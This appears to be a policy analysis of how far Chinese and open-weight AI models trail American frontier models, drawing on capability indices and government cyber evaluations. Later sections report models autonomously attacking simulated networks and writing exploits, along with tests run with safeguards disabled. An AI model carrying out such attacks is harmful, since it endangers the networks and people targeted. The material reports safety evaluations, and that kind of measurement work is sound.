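In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue that the lag moves in cycles rather than along a single trend line, and that every benchmark reflects the period in which researchers designed it. In each cycle, a leading company finds a new method, such as training models to reason at length, and pulls ahead. The others then work out what it did and catch up. If this account is right, a lag measured late in one cycle will be a poor guide to how long the next advance will take to spread.

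### Kimi K3 on two indices

Moonshot's Kimi K3, announced in July 2026, was about one and a half months behind the American frontier on one well-known index and about five months behind on another. The indices combine their benchmarks in different ways.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) draws on 41 benchmarks and uses a version of item response theory. The formula in Epoch AI's *Methodology* is

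expected score = σ(α × (C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D the difficulty of the benchmark and α its slope, which measures how sharply the benchmark separates models of similar ability. CAISI's version has no slope. Epoch AI gives the example of two benchmarks of equal difficulty, WeirdML with a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI with a slope of 0.21. As a model's capability rises from 140 to 150, its expected score goes from 39 to 59 per cent on WeirdML and from 25 to 72 per cent on ARC-AGI. A result on ARC-AGI therefore says more about where a model in that range stands. Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It estimates the slopes and difficulties from the results and sets no weights by hand.

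Artificial Analysis, a company that tests commercial models, calculates its index as a weighted average of test scores and chooses the weights itself. A month before Kimi K3 appeared, Artificial Analysis (2026) announced a shift towards agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps with software tools. In the new index, a test of professional office work counted for 20 per cent, work at a computer's command line for 16, customer service for a bank for 14 and scientific programming for 8. These agentic and coding tests made up 58 per cent of the index, and tests of knowledge, science and reasoning over long documents made up the rest.

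The table shows the lags that scaling01 calculated from the two indices. The projections count from the announcement of Mythos Preview on 7 April.

| Method | Index | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 matched to American models | Artificial Analysis | 1.5 |
| Distance between national trend lines | Artificial Analysis | 2.9 |
| Kimi K3 matched to American models | ECI | 5.3 |
| Distance between national trend lines | ECI | 6.1 |
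| Moonshot's trend line projected to Mythos Preview's score | ECI | 8.6 |
| China's trend line projected to Mythos Preview's score | ECI | 11 |

On the Artificial Analysis index, Kimi K3 came between Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, which had been out for 49 and 37 days. The lag was therefore between 1.2 and 1.6 months. On the ECI, Kimi K3's provisional score of 155.5 fell between those of two OpenAI models, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, which had been out for four to five months.

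Kimi K3 did best on the kinds of work that Artificial Analysis weights most heavily. It matched the best American models at coding, but it did worse than the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that counts towards the ECI. scaling01 objects that Artificial Analysis picks its weights by hand and ignores how difficult each benchmark is, so the blogger treats its index as a measure of everyday usefulness. The blogger also used earlier models to work out how the two indices usually relate, and from Kimi K3's score on the Artificial Analysis index predicted an ECI of 158.3. That is almost three points above the provisional score, though the difference is within the margin of error.

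The indices also lead to different projections. If the trends continued, Chinese models would overtake American ones on the Artificial Analysis index in late 2027, but never on the ECI.

The projections to Mythos Preview look much longer than the other lags partly because they start earlier. Kimi K3 came out 100 days after Mythos Preview. Moonshot's projected line reaches Mythos Preview's score on 23 December 2026, which is 5.3 months after Kimi K3's release and 8.6 months after Mythos Preview was announced. The longer figure is the relevant one for defenders, since they could begin work in April.

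The indices disagree in a similar way about other Chinese models. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses the Artificial Analysis index, puts DeepSeek V4 Pro 2.2 months behind, while CAISI found a lag of eight months. The paper puts GLM-5.2 at 3.4 months behind, while CAISI judged that model equal to GPT-5.2, which was six months old. The shorter lags may be useful to a company that wants a programming assistant, but the CAISI and ECI estimates are better evidence for forecasting dangers, which requires a broader measure with harder tests.

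Even those estimates can mislead about a particular danger because, as Ho and colleagues acknowledge, one number cannot really capture a model's abilities. They found that Claude models did better at coding than their overall scores predicted and worse on GeoBench, which uses images, while Google's models did the reverse.

Artificial Analysis has revised its index since July. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* now gives office work, coding, science and general ability a quarter of the weight each. If the measured lag differs between versions of the index, the change may therefore come from the tests rather than the models.

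### What public comparisons leave out

All these estimates compare models that outsiders can test, and date them by their release. If each side has a capability for some time before it releases a model, then

published lag = true lag + follower's delay − leader's delay

When American companies hold models back, the published lag is too short. When Chinese companies do so, it is too long.

American companies certainly hold models back. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) describes leading models spending months in internal use before release, and gives the example of an OpenAI model that had reached gold-medal standard in a mathematics competition but would stay private for months. The delay may since have grown. Mills's *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Axios, November 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources, who described internal models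 far more powerful than the public ones. According to the report, many employees no longer believed these models could be released safely, and some wanted to keep future models for internal use only. If the companies did that, the public American frontier would stop advancing and Chinese models would appear to catch up, whatever the real gap.

Defenders gain from the longer true lag only if the company tells them what its internal model can do or gives government testers access to that model.

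China may also have unreleased models. Soon after the release of GLM-5.2, Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, said it was "quite possible they have things privately that are really, really good". Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* reports his warning and the opposing view of Pukar Hamal, who runs the company SecurityPal AI and thought China lacked the advanced chips and data to build a competitive frontier model. Stamos offered no evidence of such a private model, and Hamal's argument does not rule one out. Public benchmarks cannot settle the question. If such a model exists, the true lag is shorter than the published one, and China may already have the capability that American testers are warning about.

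Benchmark scores also reveal little about how much computing a model needs to achieve them. scaling01 argues that Kimi K3 reasons less efficiently than American models, so equal scores hide a remaining American advantage and the published lag is too short. Kimi K3's successor has a similar weakness. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that the model produced 150 million tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write) to complete the index, against a median of 87 million for comparable models.

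The published lag may be too long for tasks where repeated attempts help and success is easy to check, as with many hacking tasks. DeepSeek V4 Pro cost Artificial Analysis four cents a task in June, compared with 99 cents for GPT-5.5, so a user could afford about 25 attempts with V4 Pro for the price of one with GPT-5.5. Prices are an imperfect guide to efficiency, however, because they also reflect what a company chooses to charge. CAISI partly controls for efficiency by capping the tokens a model may use on agentic tasks. It also compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model of similar ability and price, and found V4 Pro cheaper on five of seven benchmarks.

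Scores also don't measure how many copies of a model each country can run. If a state has fewer advanced chips than the United States, a lag calculated from scores alone will understate how far behind it is in the total work its models can do.

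## What the measured lag has been since 2023

Chinese developers were more than a year behind American ones in early 2024. By January 2025 the lag had fallen to about four months, and since then it has ranged from about two to nine months, depending on the date and the test. The sharpest fall came before the White House published the Action Plan.

### Chinese models against American ones

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. No Chinese model beat it on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) until May 2024, and that 14-month lag is the longest Epoch AI has recorded.

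China's next catch-up was much faster. On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, 130 days later. Raschka also puts R1 130 days behind, using Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which scores models from different years on one scale. But R1 still trailed OpenAI's best model, the full version of o1, which had come out in December and scored about three points higher on the ECI. DeepSeek came within a point of the full o1 in May 2025, five months after its release, with a revised R1.

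CAISI's first two reports on Chinese models gave scores but did not estimate the lag in months. In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The gap was widest in hacking and software engineering, where the best American model solved over 20 per cent more tasks than DeepSeek V3.1. The second report covered Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released on 6 November 2025. It did worse than Claude Opus 4 on two hacking benchmarks and on software repair, where it scored 56 per cent to Opus 4's 67. Opus 4 had been released five and a half months before Kimi K2 Thinking, so the lag on these tasks was longer than that. On one of the two mathematics tests, however, Kimi K2 Thinking narrowly beat GPT-5, released three months earlier.

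Epoch AI's average lag of seven months covers 2023 to 2025. At the end of 2025, no Chinese model had outscored OpenAI's o3, which was then eight months old. Kimi K2.5 did so in January 2026.

The table lists the Chinese–American comparisons in date order. Where it gives a range, the Chinese model scored between two American models, and the ends of the range are the ages of those two models.

| Chinese model | American model | Measure | Source | Lag in months |
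|---|---|---|---|---|
| First to beat GPT-4, May 2024 | GPT-4 | ECI | Epoch AI | 14 |
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | First o1 models | Progress Index | Raschka | 4.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.1, August 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Hacking and software tests | CAISI | At least 3 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, November 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Hacking and software tests | CAISI | More than 5.5 |
| Best available each day, 2023–2025 | Best available each day | ECI | Epoch AI | 7 on average (4 to 14) |
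| Kimi K2.5, January 2026 | GPT-5 and o3 | ECI | Epoch AI | 5.7 to 9.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | GPT-5 | Nine benchmarks | CAISI | 8 |
| Kimi K2.6, April 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 | ECI | Epoch AI | 5.0 to 8.4 |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | GPT-5.2 | Nine benchmarks | CAISI | 6 |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.3-Codex | ECI | scaling01 | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, weights published November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | Progress Index | Raschka | 2.1 |

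The lags for Opus 4 and the ranges are calculated from release dates, not taken from the sources' own estimates. They are also less exact than they look. Epoch AI's margin of error for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148 to 159 points, or from just above o3 to about the level of GPT-5.5 Pro. Much of that uncertainty would shift all the models' scores in the same direction, so the ranking is more reliable than the individual scores.

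### Open-weight models against closed ones

Epoch AI found that between January 2023 and October 2025, open-weight models lagged closed ones by an average of three months, while Chinese models lagged American ones by seven. People often use the first lag as a stand-in for the second, because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed. But some Chinese models, such as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, are closed, and American companies also publish weights. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, was only 71 days behind the closed frontier by Raschka's count. American releases like this one help explain why the open–closed lag was shorter.

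In December 2026 the order was reversed. The best American open-weight model was Amazon's Ergo, whose weights came out on 1 December. It was 175 days behind the closed frontier, about three months further behind than Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Epoch AI's more recent average lag of four months, for 1 January to 28 May 2026, depends on a generous definition of catching up. Epoch AI recalculated its index many times on random samples of the benchmark results, and counted an open-weight model as level with an older closed one if the open model came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations. If the open model's best estimate had to be higher, the average lag would be six months. That two-month difference is larger than the apparent rise from three months to four since the earlier study.

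Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reaches a similar figure by another method. It uses data from METR, which measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. Closed models could complete tasks 1.74 times as long as open models could, and their task length was doubling every 5.5 months, which gives a lag of 4.4 months. Open models' task length was doubling every 3.9 months. At that rate they would reach the closed models' current level in about three months and, if both trends continued, overtake them in about eleven. Mozilla campaigns for open-source software and describes its calculation as a simplified reproduction of METR's, so its projection is weak evidence that open models will overtake closed ones.

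The lag is longer in some narrower skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a visual reasoning test, published in September 2026, in which models examined photos of half-built IKEA furniture. The best score rose from 28 to 80 per cent in ten months, and open-weight models trailed by about seven months.

| Date or period | Open-weight models | Source | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
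| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | Raschka | 71 days |
| January 2023 to October 2025 | Best available | Epoch AI | 3 months on average |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | Raschka | 130 days |
| January to May 2026 | Best available | Epoch AI | 4 months on average, or 6 on the stricter test |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Raschka | 95 days |
| September 2026 | Trend in task length | Mozilla | 4.4 months |
| 4 November 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Raschka | 64 days |
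| 1 December 2026 | Amazon Ergo | Raschka | 175 days |
| 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Raschka | 93 days |

Raschka counts from the day the weights became public, which is the right date for someone who wants to download a model. But the Chinese government could have used Kimi K3.1 Pro when Moonshot first offered it in October, so the Chinese–American lag on this index was somewhat shorter than 64 days.

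### Why the lag grows between releases

The table lists two lags for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337 on the Progress Index. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level on 1 September, 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November. No better open-weight model came out in the next 29 days, so by 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days.

American releases in the meantime did not affect this figure. Raschka would have counted 93 days even if Anthropic had not released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 368. The gap in points, however, widens when the leader releases a better model and narrows only when the follower does.

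Suppose that each new model from the follower arrives L months behind the frontier, and that R months pass before the next one. Then

longest lag = L + R

average lag = L + R/2

Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that the company expects this interval to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all access to overseas computing. If Moonshot were China's only developer and each of its models arrived 64 days behind, the lag would average five months and reach a maximum of eight with six-month intervals, or average eight months and reach a maximum of 14 with 12-month intervals. China has several strong developers, so another company's release would usually reduce the lag sooner.

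Some of those companies are running late as well. Z.ai has delayed its next flagship, GLM-5.5, because of American restrictions on computing and on learning from American models' outputs, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026). Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind. This forecast is plausible, since a lag of two months would grow to nine if no Chinese developer improved on Kimi K3.1 Pro for seven months. A nine-month lag would still be shorter than the one after GPT-4.

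### Gaps in percentages

Some widely quoted figures measure the gap in scores and don't estimate it in time. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 per cent and concludes that it "has closed almost completely". Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 9 per cent in May 2026 and 6 per cent in June, after an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published by China Daily, a state newspaper with an interest in showing that China is catching up, gave a figure of around 3 per cent.

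The percentage gap between two scores depends on where the scale starts, so a gap of 2.7 per cent does not show how far behind China is. For example, Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on the ECI in April 2026 and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4, a gap of about 5 per cent. If Epoch AI had set every score 100 points lower, the gap between the same models would be 13 per cent.

For the same reason, figures from different sources can't be combined into a trend. Doing so would suggest that the gap more than tripled between the Stanford report and May, then shrank by two-thirds by October. Bloomberg Intelligence's own figures are more informative because they use the same measure throughout, and they show the gap narrowing up to June. However, they don't show how many months a defender has.

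Time-based measures disagree too. SPAR (2026), a research programme in AI safety, compared 447 models and found that the gap between Chinese and American models varied almost fivefold depending on the metric. Developers' own scores were on average five percentage points higher than independent ones, but this difference was about the same in both countries, so it does not explain the variation.

### Whether the lag is closing

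Kimi K3 convinced many observers in July 2026 that China had caught up. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that an assumed US lead of six to 12 months might have collapsed. According to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, wrote that the model had overturned the "conventional wisdom" of a six- to eight-month lag. Both relied on Kimi K3's high ranking among commercial models. A week later, British and American government testers found it well behind in hacking.

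The better evidence that the lag is shrinking comes from measures that track successive models. The lag measured by CAISI fell from eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro to six for GLM-5.2, although CAISI dropped abstract reasoning from its tests between the two evaluations. On the ECI, the American model just ahead of Moonshot's latest was 5.7 months old in January, 5.0 in April and 4.4 in July. On the Progress Index, the lag at release fell from 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 to 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. All three measures show a decline, but none of the series is long enough to establish a trend.

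Evidence for a stable or widening gap comes mostly from open-weight models and from the last weeks of 2026. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in 2024, about the same as Kimi K3.1 Pro two years later, so open-weight models as a group have made little progress on this measure. The Chinese position also worsened in the autumn. By 8 December, American companies held all of the top ten places on Artificial Analysis's main index, according to Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* ("Chinese models all fall out of the top 10; has the US-China AI gap widened again?", 2026). The best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, scored 47 against 65 for Claude Fable 5.2, a gap of 18 points, compared with four in January.

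Part of that increase comes from a change in the index. The new version gives 60 per cent of the weight to non-public questions and 55 per cent to complex agentic tasks, and Chinese models do worse on both. But new American models also widened the gap. Huxiu reports that it went from 12 points to 18 in little more than a month, as the best American score rose by seven points and the best Chinese score by one.

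An 18-point gap is compatible with Raschka's figure of about three months, because American models were improving quickly. A given lag means a larger difference in ability when the leader improves faster. The frontier has recently advanced by 14 ECI points a year, so a six-month lag equals seven points. At the six points a year that Epoch AI measured for models that do not reason at length, the same lag would equal three points. China's lag in months could therefore stay the same while the gap in ability grows.

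According to the data, the lag narrowed substantially between 2024 and early 2025, and probably narrowed by a smaller amount between January and November 2026. It has widened since then, which could just reflect the usual wait between Chinese releases. The widening would be more serious if the restrictions on computing made those waits permanently longer.

The record also comes from a period when Chinese developers could draw on American chips and models. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) point out in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* that the lag might therefore change if American companies slowed down. A Chinese developer that relied heavily on American models would slow down too, while one with its own methods could catch up.

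### What officials and companies say

Estimates from people involved in policy range from weeks to most of a year. In June 2026 David Sacks, who had left the White House, put the United States' lead at only six to nine months, Axios reported. Tarun Chhabra of Anthropic gave the same range after Kimi K3 came out. In Stanford FSI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, Chhabra called the company's view "pretty consistent even as new Chinese models have come out". Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy, told a congressional committee in April that the lag was "several months or more". Representative Andrew Garbarino, a Republican who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, put it at weeks.

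A lag of six to nine months fits CAISI's results for DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 and Epoch AI's long-run average. It is somewhat longer than the ECI lag for Kimi K3 and about three times Raschka's figure for the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights. Chhabra may have been counting models that Anthropic had not released, which would justify a higher estimate, but outsiders could not check it.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in the answer, because it competes with Chinese developers and campaigns for tighter export controls on chips. The case for controls is strongest if the American lead is valuable but at risk, and Anthropic has argued both points. It has written that Chinese developers are "not far behind" in model intelligence. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the company warned that they were closing the gap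 rapidly through unauthorised distillation. That warning is hard to reconcile with Chhabra's estimate of a steady six-to-nine-month lag, but the estimate is still reasonable, since government tests produced similar numbers.

Sacks had a policy to defend, since he signed the introduction to the Action Plan, which depends on America having a narrow lead. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had a similar motive when he presented CAISI's first DeepSeek report in September 2025. He credited President Trump's plan for the evaluation and described DeepSeek as "trailing far behind". CAISI's scores showed a clear American lead, but they did not show that it was a long one in time.

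Garbarino's estimate of "weeks" has some support if it refers to the day a Chinese model is released. Kimi K3 was about six weeks behind on Artificial Analysis's main index when Moonshot announced it, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was nine weeks behind on the Progress Index when its weights came out. "Weeks" is too short as a general estimate, because the lag grows after each release and is longer on broader tests. As a politician responsible for homeland security, Garbarino also has reason to stress urgency.

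### Russia, Iran and North Korea

Epoch AI, CAISI and Raschka give no lag for Russia, Iran or North Korea. Russia has its own general-purpose models, notably GigaChat from the bank Sber and the models from the search company Yandex, but they do not appear among the leaders in these comparisons. Iran and North Korea have no publicly known developer near the frontier. A secret programme is possible, though it would need large numbers of advanced chips.

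These governments can also use other countries' open-weight models, so their effective lag is that of the best model they can obtain and run, whoever developed it. On 4 November 2026, any government with suitable hardware could have downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro and would have had a lag of 64 days in general ability.

Hardware is a serious constraint for a poor or heavily sanctioned state. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so its weights need about 1.4 terabytes of memory even at four bits per parameter. Smaller models are easier to run but less capable. Mozilla found that the best open-weight model that fits on one server scored ten points below the top of Artificial Analysis's index, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below. Even so, Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched the frontier's performance within a year. If that still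 holds, a state with no AI industry and only ordinary hardware is about a year behind in general ability, roughly the same lag China had in early 2024.

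## Whether hacking ability follows on the same schedule

Most of the lags given so far are for general ability, but the preview claim is about dangers. Hacking is the best available test of that claim. American models improved suddenly at hacking in April 2026, and the British and American institutes have since tested Chinese models for the same skill. Success is also easy to check, because a model either gains control of its target or doesn't.

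### What Claude Mythos Preview could do

Before April 2025 no model could complete any of AISI's expert-level hacking tasks. A year later Mythos Preview completed them 73 per cent of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

Each of those tasks tests a single skill. A real attack combines many steps, so AISI also uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a small company's network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, from mapping the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, which was then two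 months old. Mythos Preview's results were still improving as it approached AISI's limit of 100 million tokens per attempt.

CAISI measured a narrower skill, writing exploits, which are working methods of taking control of a system through a software flaw. It used ExploitBench, a benchmark from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University. A model receives 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs the programs in web pages, and earns credit for each stage it reaches on the way to full control. Mythos Preview scored 57 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, also from April, scored 41 per cent, and Claude Opus 4.8, from May, scored 38 per cent.

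Some commentators thought Anthropic had exaggerated the danger. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* recounts their argument that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks, yet caused no catastrophe when it launched. CAISI's scores only partly support the comparison. GPT-5.5 did at least as well on a set of hacking puzzles, scoring 71 per cent to Mythos Preview's 66, but it was 16 points behind on ExploitBench. A Chinese model could likewise match Mythos Preview at puzzles but not at exploits or whole attacks.

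Anthropic restricted access to the model, and governments began to worry about others having similar abilities. In June the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI would transform attack and defence within months. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports similar concern from the chair of the Financial Stability Board, which monitors risks to the world's financial system. The feared wave of attacks had not arrived by early November. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that Linux kernel developers had repaired more than a thousand flaws in a month, but that experts had seen no corresponding rise in exploitation. That is consistent with the sceptics' view, but also with few attackers yet having such a model.

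### Single tasks and whole attacks

For its July study, AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on 70 of its single-skill tasks, with five attempts at each, and then on The Last Ones, which tests a whole attack on a network. GLM-5.2 trailed Claude Opus 4.6 by four months on the tasks, but on the network it got only about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months old. AISI's headline figure of four to seven months therefore combines a shorter lag for single skills with a longer one for whole attacks.

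DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed by five months on the tasks. On the network, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best American models at hacking, so its lag there was longer than the headline range.

Slightly lower reliability could explain why the Chinese models lag further behind on the network. If an attack requires 32 steps in a row and a model gets one chance at each, a model with a 98 per cent chance of success per step completes the attack 52 per cent of the time, while one with a 95 per cent chance completes it only 19 per cent of the time. Models can usually retry a failed step, which reduces the effect, but a small weakness still matters more in a long attack than in a single task. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to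 sustain a long plan.

AISI trusts the task results more than the range results, because it has many tasks and few ranges. But only eight of the 70 tasks were at expert level, so the finding that GLM-5.2 kept up at that level is based on 40 attempts. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the Chinese models, and thinks it may have slightly underestimated them.

The lag had shortened since 2025. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months in internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September of that year. The study did not establish how long a follower would need to match April's jump.

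### Kimi K3

Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced in July, looked like a candidate because it was close to the best American models on general tests. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Moonshot's competitor Anthropic, suspected in *Import AI 465* that Moonshot had tuned the model to those tests in a way that somewhat weakened its wider ability.

A week after the announcement, UK AISI and CAISI published much weaker results for hacking. The table compares them with the earlier results for Mythos Preview. The last column gives the average for the best American models, which the institutes did not name. In the bottom row, it gives the two highest results instead.

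| Measure | Kimi K3 | Mythos Preview | Best American models, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on ExploitBench | 32% | 57% | 76% |
| Flaws exploited to full control, of 41 | 0 | – | 20 |
| Average step reached on The Last Ones, of 32 | 17 | 22 | 28.5 |
| Complete attacks on The Last Ones, of 10 | 1 | 3 | 6 and 7 |

Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench by completing the earlier stages, such as crashing the target program. It never reached arbitrary code execution, the stage at which an attacker can make the target run any code.

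Comparing Kimi K3 with the best American models of July exaggerates how far it was from Mythos Preview's April level, because those models had overtaken Mythos Preview. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 was 44 points behind the average that Shen reported for the July models, but about 25 points behind Mythos Preview. The 25-point gap is approximate because CAISI's scores come from two reports, and GLM-5.2 scored 21 per cent in one and 24 per cent in the other.

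Kimi K3 was also fewer months behind than its scores suggest. On The Last Ones it got one step further than Opus 4.6 and finished five steps short of Mythos Preview, which puts its lag between 3.3 and 5.3 months, about the same as on the Epoch Capabilities Index. On ExploitBench it scored below GPT-5.5, so it was at least two and a half months behind there. The scores are far apart mainly because American models improved quickly in the spring and early summer.

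Kimi K3 was further behind frontier US models at attacking networks than on the office and coding work that dominates Artificial Analysis's index, where it trailed by about six weeks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible explanation.

*Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports tests by Irregular, an AI security company. At the end of 2025, every publicly tested model scored zero on CyScenarioBench, a set of multi-stage attacks. Closed models began to solve some of them in early 2026, and Kimi K3 later became the first open-weight model in Irregular's tests to do so, which again implies a lag of a few months. On FrontierCyber, a harder set in which models look for flaws in real software, Kimi K3 made progress but had no confirmed success. Irregular attributed the remaining gap more to poor reliability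 over long operations than to missing knowledge. GLM-5.2 may have stalled on The Last Ones for the same reason.

Even one complete attack in ten attempts is worrying, because an attacker with that success rate who tried ten times would have about a 65 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. On a real network, though, the failures might alert the defenders. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, and UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once someone had given it access.

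### Moonshot's own score for Kimi K3.1 Pro

*Kimi K3.1 Pro: Near the Frontier, With Its Hacking Skills Deliberately Trimmed* (Maier, 2026) summarises Moonshot's unusually candid account, given in October 2026, of its next model's hacking ability. As Moonshot gave the model more training on practical tasks, it became steadily better at finding and exploiting flaws, although the company had not tried to teach it to hack. Moonshot traced the ability to security material in the general training data and to security tasks among the practical ones. For the open-weight release, it removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

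Moonshot then measured the effect of the removal on a set of exploit-writing tasks. A version trained without it solved 90.5 per cent of them, and the released version solved 81 per cent. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 solved 33 per cent.

Moonshot's score of 81 is not directly comparable with the 76 per cent that the best American models averaged on ExploitBench, because the two tests are different. Moonshot used an internal benchmark of recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel and Node.js, which runs many web services. The model gets the source code and a short hint, has three attempts at each task, and succeeds only if it gains full control. ExploitBench covers a single program and gives partial credit.

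Kimi K3 gained full control in about a third of Moonshot's tasks but in none of the 41 on ExploitBench, so Moonshot's test was evidently much easier in this respect. Outsiders cannot check Moonshot's score, as Maier points out, and AISI did not test exploit writing when it examined Kimi K3.1 Pro. The score is therefore useful for comparing Moonshot's models with one another, but not with American ones.

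Those internal comparisons suggest that removing the security material had a limited effect. The removal more than halved the model's odds of success, from 9.5 to 4.3, but they were still over eight times those of Kimi K3. Some of the drop may also be due to chance, since it could reflect a difference of only two tasks. The percentages would fit a test of just 21 tasks, in which Kimi K3 solved seven, the untrimmed version of its successor 19 and the released version 17.

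Moonshot's account supports the assumption that followers move along the same path as leaders. If hacking ability grows out of broad training in programming, a company that makes its model a better programming assistant will also make it better at hacking, whether or not it intends to. The account also shows that Moonshot had a version better at hacking than the one it released.

### Harder networks

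By the autumn the best models could complete The Last Ones more than half the time, and AISI had built harder ranges. In December AISI published results on three of these ranges for Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June.

*Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) describes the first range, Doing Life, as a small company network with antivirus software on every machine. The model starts inside the network and has to complete 23 steps. Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three of ten attempts and reached step 20 on average, while Mythos 5 completed it twice and reached step 19 on average. In the advanced version, the model starts outside the network, with no passwords and only a vulnerable website to attack. Kimi K3.1 Pro completed that attack once in ten attempts. Mythos 5 never did, although it once reached step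 21.

These results don't show that the Chinese model was better. Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate of about 7 to 65 per cent, and two successes with a rate of about 3 to 56 per cent. The similar average number of steps is better evidence that the two models were close. Refusals don't explain the result, because AISI had disabled Mythos 5's safeguards. Kimi K3.1 Pro refused nothing, and Martin notes that AISI did not have to modify it.

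Neither model completed the third range, Zero Energy, in 12 attempts. AISI spent five months building it with the security company SpecterOps. In earlier ranges, the designers planted a route for the model to find, but Zero Energy has no planted route and has stronger security controls.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's two newest models solved the range in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the success counts as 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15 hours, against 43 for GPT-6 Astra. Both models built or repaired their own tools and ran experiments to test their ideas, which AISI had not seen on its ranges before.

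Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start in the test. The comparison with Kimi K3.1 Pro is fair only if the Chinese model had the same head start.

However, GPT-6 Astra also did well in a test on real software. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model found and exploited several previously unknown flaws in FrontierCyber's targets, including one in a widely used database system. GPT-5.6 Sol had missed these flaws. Kimi K3 had no confirmed success on FrontierCyber, so the Zero Energy result is not the only evidence for the American lead in finding new flaws.

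### Hacking and general ability compared

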